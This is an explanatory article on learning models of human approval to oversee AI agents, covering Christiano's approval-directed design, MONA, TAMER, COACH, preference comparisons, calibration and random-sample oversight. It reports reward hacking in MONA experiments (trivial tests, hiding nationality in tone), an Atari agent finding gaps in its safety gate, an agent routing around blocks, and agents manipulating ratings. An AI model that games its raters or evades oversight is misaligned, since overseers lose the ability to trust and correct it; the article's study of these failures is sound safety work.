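# Learning a Model of Human Approval from Sampled Judgments of an Agent's Actions

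## Why an agent needs a model of its overseer's approval

An approval model is a program that predicts how a person would rate an AI agent's actions. Agents act much faster than people can judge, so a developer who wants human judgment to govern an agent has to use a few judgments to cover many actions. The approval model learns from the ratings a person has given and estimates ratings for the actions nobody looked at.

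An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as sending an email, editing a file, or running a command. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. The overseer is the person or group whose judgments of those actions count.

Approval is the overseer's rating of a proposed action, given before anyone knows how the action turns out. It can be a yes or no, a score, or a comparison with other actions. People often rate in a hurry or without the relevant facts. Considered approval is the rating the same overseer would give with enough time and information. A query is a single request for the overseer's judgment. The approval model learns only from the answers to queries, which are reported ratings, but its users want it to predict considered approval.

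### The approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an agent of this kind in 2014 and called it approval-directed. For every action open to it, the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give after thinking about that action at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Write s for the situation, a for a candidate action and A(s, a) for the overseer's considered rating, and the rule is

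chosen action = the a that maximises E[A(s, a)]

where E is the agent's expectation, given what it knows. Christiano imagined an overseer who gets a few hours to answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In nearly all cases nobody spends those hours, and the agent works from its prediction of the answer.

An agent needs a model of its overseer's approval because people can't evaluate every plan it considers. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, according to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a blog post that defends Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents but rejects IDA, the training scheme he later built around it. An AI that did many years' worth of human work would need billions or trillions of such evaluations, and no one can hire enough people to make them.

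The agent maximises its expected rating, so the size of the gaps between the overseer's ratings matters. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and it believes that the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer would instead give the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, the agent takes the detour. The ratings have to show that a needless detour is a small mistake and a collapse is a very large one, which a ranking alone cannot do.

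### Rewarding outcomes, or copying people

The usual way to train an agent is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things and an algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of some numerical reward. The policy aims at the whole stream of rewards to come,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. No person needs to understand how the agent earned them. This is why the method can find strategies that nobody thought of, and also why it can find ways to collect the reward that nobody wanted.

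*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compared the two approaches. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded in the first step for valid, correct tests and in the second for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version used the same rewards but set γ to zero, so that each step was trained only on its own reward. That model earned less reward but wrote better code.

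A second experiment bears on the clause "before anyone knows how the action turns out". A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. When an AI rater judged the rewritten text itself, the MONA agent kept nationality out of its decisions. When the researchers instead scored the rewrite by the decision a frozen decision-maker made from it, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Scoring by results had reintroduced the outcome reward. The researchers designed these two-step tasks to produce the problem, so the tasks show how it arises but are little evidence of how common it is.

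The timing of the rating matters for a further reason, which the 2026 post takes from Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the rating a person will give tomorrow can do well by deceiving that person today. If the overseer as they are now rates the plan, the plan to deceive them scores badly, because they do not want it. (This removes one motive for manipulation and leaves others.)

Judging actions still seems to involve much of the work of judging outcomes, because the overseer has to predict what each action will lead to. An overseer who wants a rocket built, for example, has to approve the purchase of a particular bolt months before launch, and can only do so by predicting what the bolt is for. But only the consequences the overseer foresees can earn approval, so the agent gains nothing from a scheme with benefits that the overseer can't see.

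An agent that copies people can fail at a task it is able to do, though copying looks safer than either of the other approaches. An agent that does what it predicts its user would do will not hatch a plot its user would never hatch. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example of the failure. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By several natural measures of resemblance, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person never succeeds slowly. A rater would easily prefer the slow success. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that approval suits agents too weak to fool their overseer and imitation those strong enough to reproduce human behaviour well. He also notes that real systems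 tend to be strong in some respects and weak in others.

### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano accepted that the lesser of the agent's and overseer's abilities limits the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both. The overseer's relevant ability is judging actions. Many people who could not draft a good contract can say which of two contracts is better. Farquhar and colleagues likewise hold that training on approval can let an agent perform better than imitation would allow.

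Still, relying on an overseer's approval could sharply limit what an agent can achieve. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but it was brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have rated it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method would find such a move difficult or impossible to reach. The problem is worse when the overseer cannot understand the proposed action at all, as might happen with an AI inventing new nanotechnology.

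In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano proposes that the overseer judge the agent's actions with help from another approval-directed AI. If the pair can evaluate those actions, the agent is limited by their combined judgment rather than by the person's alone. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* is skeptical that this will work for very powerful systems. The disagreement is about whether an assisted overseer can keep up with the agent, and neither side offers an experiment that settles it. This limit hardly matters for an agent that books travel and files invoices, since its overseer understands everything it might usefully do.

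### Failing gracefully

The other major claim for the design is that its errors "fail gracefully". Christiano gives the example of an apathetic overseer who rates actions superficially. The resulting agent does careless work, somebody notices, and the overseer corrects it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is worse because, if it is capable, it has reason to hide the problem and resist correction. An agent that misunderstands its overseer in a simple way should likewise do too little. Christiano makes an exception for cases where the overseer approves of actions that conceal the mistake.

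He liked the design for related reasons. A developer need not settle every question in advance, because in an unforeseen situation the agent does whatever the overseer would most approve of, which can include changing how the agent itself works. The overseer and agent can also start simple and become more capable together.

An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated rating will favour actions whose estimates are too high, so it may not fail gracefully. This hardly matters when the agent has ten buttons to choose from. But if an action can be any three paragraphs of text, the agent has a huge number of candidates, and some will score well for reasons unrelated to what the overseer wants.

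There is early evidence that this happens. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person spent four hours watching an agent learn to play Atari games and stepping in to stop catastrophic actions. A model trained to imitate those interventions then took over. It prevented all of the simple catastrophes but only some of the more complex ones, where it failed on what the paper calls "adversarial examples found by the agent". The model is weak by present standards, but the agent had not been told to fool it and found its gaps while learning to score points. So the claim holds up better for a careless overseer than for a model with blind spots and an agent searching hard.

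Christiano saw this difficulty and proposed that approval should also guide the agent's internal reasoning steps, so that no part of the agent would search for errors in the ratings. Neither the Atari work nor MONA tests that idea.

### What developers do with the model

An approval model can choose among actions, as in Christiano's design. For example, the policy drafts twenty replies to a customer's complaint, the model scores them, and the agent sends the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, and the risk of picking a reply the model overrates grows with the number of drafts.

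The approval model can also supply the reward in training. The policy proposes actions, the model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to score higher. MONA is an example, although automated raters gave the approval in its language-model experiments. Training searches through far more actions than a single choice among drafts does. Any errors in the model's scores that training exploits become part of the policy's behavior, and the policy may then run without the approval model.

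The model can instead act as a gate at run time, allowing or blocking the actions the policy chooses. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks risky actions before they run, in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The gate is meant to block this, since the job might have belonged to someone else. The classifier serves the same purpose as an approval model, but it is a general language model that applies written rules and has not learned from a sample of that user's verdicts.

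A gate can block a poor proposal but cannot improve it. Compared with other uses of the approval model, a gate is also the least likely to lead the policy to exploit the model's errors, as long as the policy never learns from being stopped. That condition is easy to break. The Atari agent was still learning while its gate blocked actions, and Claude Code's agent may look for another route after a block.

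### An office agent and its loop

Suppose a firm runs an agent that handles its mail, calendars, invoices and shared files. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and its overseer would reject 100 of them (1%) if they considered every one. At thirty seconds per action, judging them all would take over 83 hours. The overseer can judge 100 a day, which takes fifty minutes. The query rate is therefore 1%, and the other 9,900 actions depend on the approval model. The queries are not targeted at actions that deserve rejection, and a random draw of 100 would contain about one of the 100 actions the overseer would reject.

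The numbers are invented but plausible. Developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day through permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and users reject 3% of these prompts. An earlier count by Anthropic implied 7%. Both figures measure reported rejections, and Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, so the share of actions users would disapprove of on reflection may be higher than either figure.

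In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano thought a good learner would need few judgments, so 100 a day might be enough. Data about what causes what, and about what people want, is plentiful, so the judgments only have to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes they desire. This argument assumes a capable learner, and it is more reassuring for ordinary actions than for unusual ones, where what the overseer wants is hardest to guess.

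Each action passes through the same loop. Say that the agent is about to forward a draft contract to a supplier.

1. **Propose.** The policy puts the action forward with some context. If the context omits that the draft contains another client's prices, neither the overseer nor the model can judge it properly.
2. **Perhaps ask.** Some rule decides whether the overseer sees this action. In Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* it is a biased coin that sends, say, 0.001% of decisions to a person. A rare kind of bad action may never come up, and an overseer who does see one may be too tired to catch it.
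3. **Predict.** The model estimates the overseer's rating, whether or not anyone asked. It can make a missed disapproval, accepting what the overseer would reject, or a false block, rejecting what the overseer would accept.
4. **Act.** The agent forwards the contract or tries something else. If the overseer's answer arrives only that evening, it comes too late to recall the email.
5. **Retrain.** The developer adds the day's judgments to the data and fits the model again. If the overseer's standards or the agent's work have changed in the meantime, old judgments mislead it. The refitted model may also change which actions the agent takes next, and so what the next day's queries can reveal.

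When something goes wrong, *Human in the counterfactual loop* distinguishes two possible causes, at least if the predictor is strong. Either the predictor failed, or the same thing would have happened with a person deciding. To find out which applies to the contract, somebody can show the overseer the proposal exactly as the model received it and ask for a verdict. That verdict is much less informative if the overseer has already heard that the supplier saw the prices.

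## Turning human judgments into a predictive model

An approval model is usually a neural network that takes a description of a situation s and a proposed action a, and returns a number. To fit it to the overseer's past answers, developers pick a formula, called the loss, that measures how far the network's output is from each answer. They then adjust the network to make the total loss as small as they can. The choice of loss depends on the kind of answer the overseer gives.

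### Four kinds of answer

The simplest answer is a yes or no. Let f(s, a) be the network's raw output, which can be any real number. The logistic function σ turns it into a probability of approval:

p = σ(f(s, a)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With y = 1 for a yes and y = 0 for a no, the logistic loss on one judgment is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the office agent proposes to forward the draft contract and the overseer says no. If the model gave approval a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. At 0.9 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.99 it is 4.61, so the loss grows as the model puts more probability on the wrong answer. If the overseer rejects one in ten of a group of actions that the model can't tell apart, the total loss is lowest when the model gives each of them a 0.9 probability of approval. The output is therefore an estimate of how often the overseer says yes.

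An overseer can also give a score h, say from 0 to 1. The usual loss is the squared error, (Â(s, a) − h)², where Â is the model's prediction. The average score minimises this loss, and it is what an approval-directed agent needs, since the agent maximises the expected rating. But people use scales inconsistently, so the same email may get 0.7 on Monday and 0.5 on Friday.

Comparisons avoid some of this, because the overseer only has to say which of two actions is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each action a score r and sets

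P(overseer prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the overseer's actual choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares the model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

When a model is trained only on comparisons, its predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the model can pick the best of twenty draft replies, but its scores don't show whether that reply is fit to send. A developer who wants to block unacceptable actions therefore has to set a zero point. One way is to include "stop and ask me" among the options the overseer compares, and to block any action that scores below it.

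Finally, the overseer can name a better action, a*. The imitation loss is −log π(a* | s), where π(a* | s) is the probability the model assigns to a*. This trains a model of what the overseer would do, with the drawbacks of copying people. But the overseer evidently prefers a* to the action the agent proposed, so a developer can instead treat the correction as a comparison, train on it with the Bradley-Terry loss, and continue to predict approval.

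### Three comparisons turned into scores

A customer hasn't paid, and the agent could send a polite reminder (A), ask the accounts manager what to do (B), or threaten legal action (C). The overseer prefers A to B, B to C and A to C.

If all three scores start at 0, the model gives each of these answers a probability of 0.5, and the total loss is 3 × 0.693 = 2.08. Now raise A's score to t, lower C's to −t and leave B at 0. The gaps are t, t and 2t, so the loss becomes

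−2 log σ(t) − log σ(2t)

At t = 1 this is 0.75, and at t = 5 it is 0.01. It keeps falling as t grows, so no value of t is best, and the scores diverge. Three consistent answers don't show how strong the preferences are.

Developers deal with this by adding a penalty on large scores. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared scores, the best t is about 1.35. A then scores 1.35, B scores 0 and C scores −1.35, and the model predicts that the overseer will prefer A to B 79% of the time and A to C 94% of the time. The overseer's answers determined the order of the scores, but the penalty determined the size of the gaps, so a weaker penalty would have produced bigger gaps from the same answers.

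Repeated answers would help. If the overseer picked A over B in eight cases out of ten, the data alone would put the gap near log(8/2), or 1.39. But that number still measures how reliably the overseer picks A, not how much better A is. An overseer would always rather see a client's name spelled correctly than misspelled, and keep the firm's money than wire it to a fraudster. Both gaps come out very large, so you can't tell from the scores that wiring the money is a far worse mistake than misspelling the name.

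### What a rating has to mean

This problem occurs in Christiano's bridge example, where the agent accepts a 1% chance of collapse because the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0.

Fixing this requires surprisingly fine ratings. Let d be the rating of a needless detour when the bridge is sound, and keep the other ratings the same. The detour's expected rating is 0.99d + 0.01, and driving has 0.99, so the agent takes the detour only if d is above 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. A rating of 0.95 sounds like mild criticism, but it would still lead the agent to drive. If the chance of collapse were 1 in 10,000, d would have to be above 0.9999. No one rates that precisely by hand. Because the scale stops at 0, the overseer has to rate every ordinary mistake just below 1 to leave enough room for the catastrophe. A scale that allowed a rating of −1,000 would be easier to use.

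Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of Christiano's 2014 essay, gives a second remedy, which is for the overseer to rate the action by what the agent knew. Even if the overseer can see that the bridge is safe, driving across then gets a high rating only if the agent knows it too. If the agent doesn't know, the detour is the best action and gets the 1, so a crude scale works. But the overseer has to find out what the agent knew and was considering. Christiano thinks the overseer should probably use both remedies. He also notes that an agent able to predict the overseer's answer exactly wouldn't need a scale, because the numbers are there to help it handle uncertainty.

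A yes-or-no model runs into the same problem when a developer uses it as a gate. A 99% chance of approval is high enough for a calendar entry but rather low for a bank transfer. If M is the harm from a missed disapproval and B is the harm from a false block, the gate should block whenever (1 − p)M is greater than pB, where p is the chance of approval. When M is a thousand times B, it should block any action with less than about a 99.9% chance of approval. Somebody has to supply M and B, since yes-or-no answers don't contain them.

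### Learning approval from examples

Christiano also sketched how an agent could learn approval from rated examples alone, without understanding any description of approval. In the protocol below, approval_T(a) is the overseer's rating of action a at time T.

1. The agent keeps a probabilistic model of two sequences, its own observations and the overseer's ratings.
2. At time T it estimates approval_T(a) for each action it could take, and takes the action with the highest estimate.
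3. The clock moves to T + 1 and the agent records what it now observes.
4. The overseer may enter a rating for any action at any time, including an action that the agent considered and never took.
5. The agent updates its model and starts again.

Because the fourth step is optional, the overseer never rates most actions, and the agent acts on the rating they would give if they did. Christiano contrasts this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward and so has a reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward. His agent picks each action for that action's own rating, and he expects it not to try to manipulate the ratings.

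That expectation seems too optimistic. The ratings arrive after the action, and Christiano notes that what the overseer does later depends on what the agent does now. An action that would persuade the overseer to rate it highly would therefore get a high estimate. This is the same worry Demski has about tomorrow's rating. The obvious defence is to collect the rating before the agent acts.

Christiano also warns that someone other than the overseer might get access to the ratings, and that false entries could influence the agent as soon as it expects them. The agent might also settle on a wrong explanation of where the ratings come from. Christiano wouldn't use the protocol where the stakes are high, but he later decided that it was the closest of his sketches to how developers train AI systems.

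### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) had already introduced a working system of this general kind, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to those signals and takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores signals it might earn later, which UT Austin, where Knox and Stone worked, describes as a discount factor of 0. MONA used the same setting sixteen years later. The argument for this setting is that the trainer has already considered the consequences of the agent's actions, so the agent doesn't need to.

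At each time step, the agent checks for a signal h from the trainer. If it finds one, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and shifts the weights of its model in proportion to that error. Otherwise it learns nothing, because the trainer may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped giving feedback.

Because trainers take time to react, it is hard to tell which action a signal refers to. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up speed, and the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has moved on by the time the trainer reacts. Knox and Stone therefore split each signal among recent actions according to the probability that the trainer meant each one. For Mountain Car, they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a time step ends, the latest action gets no credit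 because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The action before it overlaps the 0.4-second window by 0.1 seconds and gets 25% of the credit. The two before that get 37.5% each.

In Knox and Stone's experiments, human feedback helped agents learn quickly at the start much more than it improved their final performance. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After the trainers had done two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. A genetic algorithm eventually reached 586,103 lines a game, but it took 3,000 games and learned nothing in the first 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Nineteen people trained agents for Mountain Car. Those agents beat a standard reinforcement learner tuned for long-run performance during the first five episodes, and after that the two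 did about equally well.

TAMER's linear model could not cope with raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network that read the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Their loss was

w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the signal h referred to that action. They allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. A 15-minute session produced only about 1,000 signals, so they economised in two ways. Before any person was involved, they trained part of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct them. They also stored every signal and trained on it repeatedly.

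Nine trainers each spent 15 minutes with the agent. On average the agents passed their trainers' own bowling scores after 7 minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. Agents trained with the original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. This is decent evidence that a person can train an agent past their own level at a task they can judge. But trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw, before pressing a key. They were rating results, which is easier in bowling, where the results come at once, than in overseeing a contract, where they don't.

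### Feedback that depends on the agent

TAMER models the trainer's judgments as a fixed function of situation and action. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers instead expect more as the agent improves, but they didn't test this.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent behaved before. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, and to respond to each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route. The first step of that route got an average of 9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved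 passably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback behaves like what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its policy π, and V is the total it can expect if it follows π from the start. The advantage is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If the bad route is worth 0, the passable one 5 and the best one 10, then the passable route has an advantage of +5 for a bad dog and −5 for a good one.

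The fit is imperfect. For a dog that always takes the passable route, the advantage of taking it again is 0, yet that dog's trainers gave the harshest average feedback. The difference between the passable and good groups wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence for the broad claim that feedback depends on past behaviour than for the exact formula.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), skips the model of the trainer and plugs the feedback f straight into the update of the policy's parameters θ:

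change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α sets the step size and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more common and criticism makes it rarer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended this to deep networks, with feedback of −1, 0 or 1. The "convergent" in the name needs some qualification. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can end up with sub-optimal behaviour under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges under all three.

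COACH learns only while somebody is giving feedback, so it can't replace an absent overseer, but its finding about people still matters for approval models. Suppose the office agent used to write terrible emails, and the overseer welcomed a mediocre one. Three months later the agent writes well, and the overseer rejects a similar email. A model that pools the two judgments predicts something in between. A related problem arises when trainers stop praising good behaviour once it becomes routine, because a model that treats the fading praise as a lower rating can unlearn what it had right. Asking "would you let this go out?" instead of "how is the agent doing?" should help, and so should storing the date and agent version with each judgment. Comparisons should also help, because the overseer then judges each option against the other one on the screen.

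### Comparisons at scale

Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons on far harder tasks. They trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the true reward. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called it a tie, or said they couldn't tell. The model assigned a reward to every step, added up the rewards in each clip, and put the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and threw out the "can't tell" answers.

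Three processes ran at once. The agent acted and used ordinary reinforcement learning to earn more predicted reward. A program chose pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to the person to compare. The model was continually refitted to these comparisons.

Several details made this work better in early tests. The researchers trained an ensemble, usually of three models, each on a different resampling of the comparisons, and averaged the outputs. They penalised large weights, the same fix used in the invoice example. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so one careless click adds at most 3.0 to the loss.

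On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task, where they were better because the researchers had told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

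The Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each of the seven games. When a program answered the comparisons instead, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. With human answers, the Qbert agent failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers beat ordinary reinforcement learning because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

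The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. With 800 comparisons, another robot learned to run on one leg, and with about 1,300, a car in the video game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. For Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps for which the agent trained. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

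The researchers then removed or changed parts of the method one at a time, using programmed answers:

- **Choosing queries at random.** The full method asked about pairs on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.
- **Training the model only once.** When all the comparisons came from the start of training, results were poor. The agent moved on to behaviour that the model had never seen, and the model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.
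- **Single frames instead of clips.** On the robotics tasks, matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips told the model more per clip and less per frame.
- **Scores instead of comparisons.** Here the program gave the true total reward of each clip, and the model fitted it by squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot. On Atari neither was consistently better.
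- **No ensemble, and no penalty on large weights.** The researchers ran both versions too, but they draw no separate lesson from either.

The result about training only once matters most for the office agent, whose behaviour also changes after the first batch of judgments. However, people in the experiment were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", so they judged short stretches of results rather than proposed actions, and the agent maximised predicted reward over a long horizon. The fitting method also applies to proposed actions, but the experiment doesn't test approval-directed behaviour.

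Developers of chat models still use the comparison loss and a separately trained scorer, and they still collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Their raters compare whole replies, or sometimes judge single steps of a model's reasoning. The scorer usually starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so it needs far less training to interpret the replies. Some developers skip the scorer and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, which is simpler but gives them no separate model to use as a gate.

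### When rejections are rare

The Atari comparisons were informative partly because one clip was usually better than the other. An overseer who judges an office agent's actions approves almost all of them. With 100 random queries a day and a 1% rejection rate, the overseer makes 3,000 judgments a month, of which about 30 are rejections. A model that approves everything would be 99% accurate on this data but would miss every action the overseer rejected.

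A common fix is to give rejections more weight in the loss. If each rejection counts 99 times, the two kinds of answer carry equal total weight, and the model can no longer do well by ignoring one of them. But this also multiplies the predicted odds of disapproval by 99, so the developer has to divide them by 99 afterward. For example, if the weighted model gives an action a 90% chance of disapproval, the odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by 99 makes them 1 to 11, so the corrected estimate is about 8%. If the developer discards some of the approvals instead, the same correction applies with a different factor.

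Weighting adds no information. There are still only 30 rejections from the month, and they may not include a case of the agent sending one client's prices to another.

When bad actions are rare, most of the actions that even a good model blocks can also be good ones. Suppose the model catches 90 of the day's 100 bad actions and wrongly blocks 2% of the 9,900 good ones. It then blocks 288 actions, 198 of them wrongly, so fewer than a third of its blocks are correct. Users who see this may start overriding the gate without checking.

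### Calibration

A gate that weighs the harm of errors needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that the overseer rejects about 10% of the actions to which the model gives a 10% chance of disapproval, and likewise for other probabilities. To check calibration, a developer collects judgments that weren't used to fit the model, groups them by predicted probability and counts the rejections in each group. If the overseer rejected 50 of the 200 actions given a 10% chance, the actual rate is 25%, and the model greatly underestimates disapproval for that group.

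The developer can correct the probabilities simply by replacing the raw output f with αf + β, choosing α and β to minimise the logistic loss on fresh judgments. As long as α is positive, this changes the probabilities but keeps the actions in the same order.

Calibration alone is not enough. A model that gives every action a 1% chance of disapproval is perfectly calibrated for the office agent, but it gives a lunch invitation and a leaked contract the same score. Calibration is also hard to check at low predicted risks, where it matters most. To be reasonably sure that actions marked 0.1% carry no more risk than that, the overseer would have to judge about 3,000 of them without rejecting one, which would use a month of queries on actions that look harmless. These tests all measure agreement with the answers people gave, which may differ from what they would say on reflection.

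### The actions nobody judged

The office agent also produces 9,900 actions a day that no one rates, and these are worth using. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, defines the general problem as one where an agent can observe its reward in a small set of situations, must do well in a larger set where it can't, and may use its experience from both. The Atari agents trained with human feedback learned in much the same way, since for nearly all of their 50 million steps the only reward they had was the model's prediction.

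A riskier idea is to train the approval model itself on invented labels. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) tried a version that gives every unlabelled step a reward of zero and trains the model on these zeros together with the real labels. Zero is a fair guess if most unlabelled steps are unremarkable.

For the office agent, the matching guess would be that the overseer approves of every unjudged action. This would be right 99% of the time, but the overseer would reject about 99 of the unjudged actions and only about one of the 100 judged ones. If the actions the overseer would reject look alike, the training data will contain 99 false approvals of them for each true rejection, and the model will learn to predict approval. TAMER's rule of learning nothing from unjudged actions is much safer here.

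A model can learn what its inputs look like from actions nobody has judged. Warnell and colleagues did this by training their network to compress game screens before anyone had rated a throw. A developer could likewise train a model on the firm's old emails and invoices, then use the few real judgments only to teach it which of them the overseer minds.

### Written rules instead of labels

Large language models have had so much of this preparation that a developer can skip the fitting. The developer writes rules for what the agent may and may not do, gives the model those rules along with the proposed action and its context, and asks whether the action is allowed. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, works roughly like this.

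Christiano's essay anticipated the idea. In what he called the easy case, the developer has a system that can answer questions in ordinary language, and asks it how the overseer would rate each action after careful thought. This was a thought experiment in 2014, but it can now be done in a few lines of code. The model's answer may not match the overseer's.

Rules have a clear advantage over a fitted model where rejections are rare. A rule such as "Never send one client's prices to another" covers a case that may not turn up in a month of random queries. Rules are also easier to update. An overseer who changes their mind can edit a rule, while a fitted model won't reflect the change until there are enough new judgments to outweigh the old ones.

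But people can't write down everything they would object to, and a rule such as "don't share confidential files" leaves the model to decide what counts as confidential. It may interpret the rule sensibly but differently from the overseer. And if such a model puts the chance of an objection at 5%, the overseer may object at a different rate. A developer can help with both problems by putting some of the overseer's past judgments in the prompt as examples and using others to recalibrate the model's probabilities. So a firm that switches to written rules should keep asking its overseer to judge actions, at least to measure how often the model is wrong.

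## Asking the overseer about a random sample of actions

Someone has to decide which of the office agent's actions the overseer will review, whether the approval model learned from examples or follows written rules. The simplest method is to pick them at random. Christiano based a scheme for overseeing agents on this method, which also gives a developer an unbiased estimate of how often the model and the overseer disagree.

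### The human in the counterfactual loop

People who write about autonomous machines usually distinguish systems that run unsupervised, systems that do what a human tells them, and systems that a human watches and can override. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano adds a fourth arrangement. "Counterfactual" refers to the judgment a person would have given if the system had asked for one.

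1. The agent flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%.
2. On heads, it sends the decision to a human with the relevant context. The human may answer long after the agent has acted.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent predicts what the human would say if it had come up heads.
4. The agent acts on that prediction as if the human had really given the answer.
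5. When a real answer arrives, the predictor learns from it.

At a sampling rate of 0.001%, the office agent's overseer would get one query every ten days. The overseer could then spend an afternoon on it, reading the full email thread and calling the client. That answer would be much closer to considered approval than a thirty-second verdict. One person could also cover many machines, since a thousand such agents would produce 100 queries a day in total.

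The coin also makes the prediction precise. Provided the predictor can't tell how the coin will land, it makes an ordinary conditional prediction of what the overseer will answer if the coin comes up heads. When the coin does come up heads, the overseer gives a definite answer. Asking only what the overseer would think of an action leaves unclear how long they have and what they get to see.

Christiano gives two reasons for not cutting the query rate to zero. Overseers who never judge anything forget how, although one person can stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions from thousands of machines. The predictor also needs data. A strong predictor needs few judgments because it can already predict much of what people want, but a weak one needs them regularly. At one query every ten days and a 1% rejection rate, the office overseer would reject something about once in three years, so a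 query rate of 0.001% only makes sense for a strong predictor or for a large fleet of agents that share their data.

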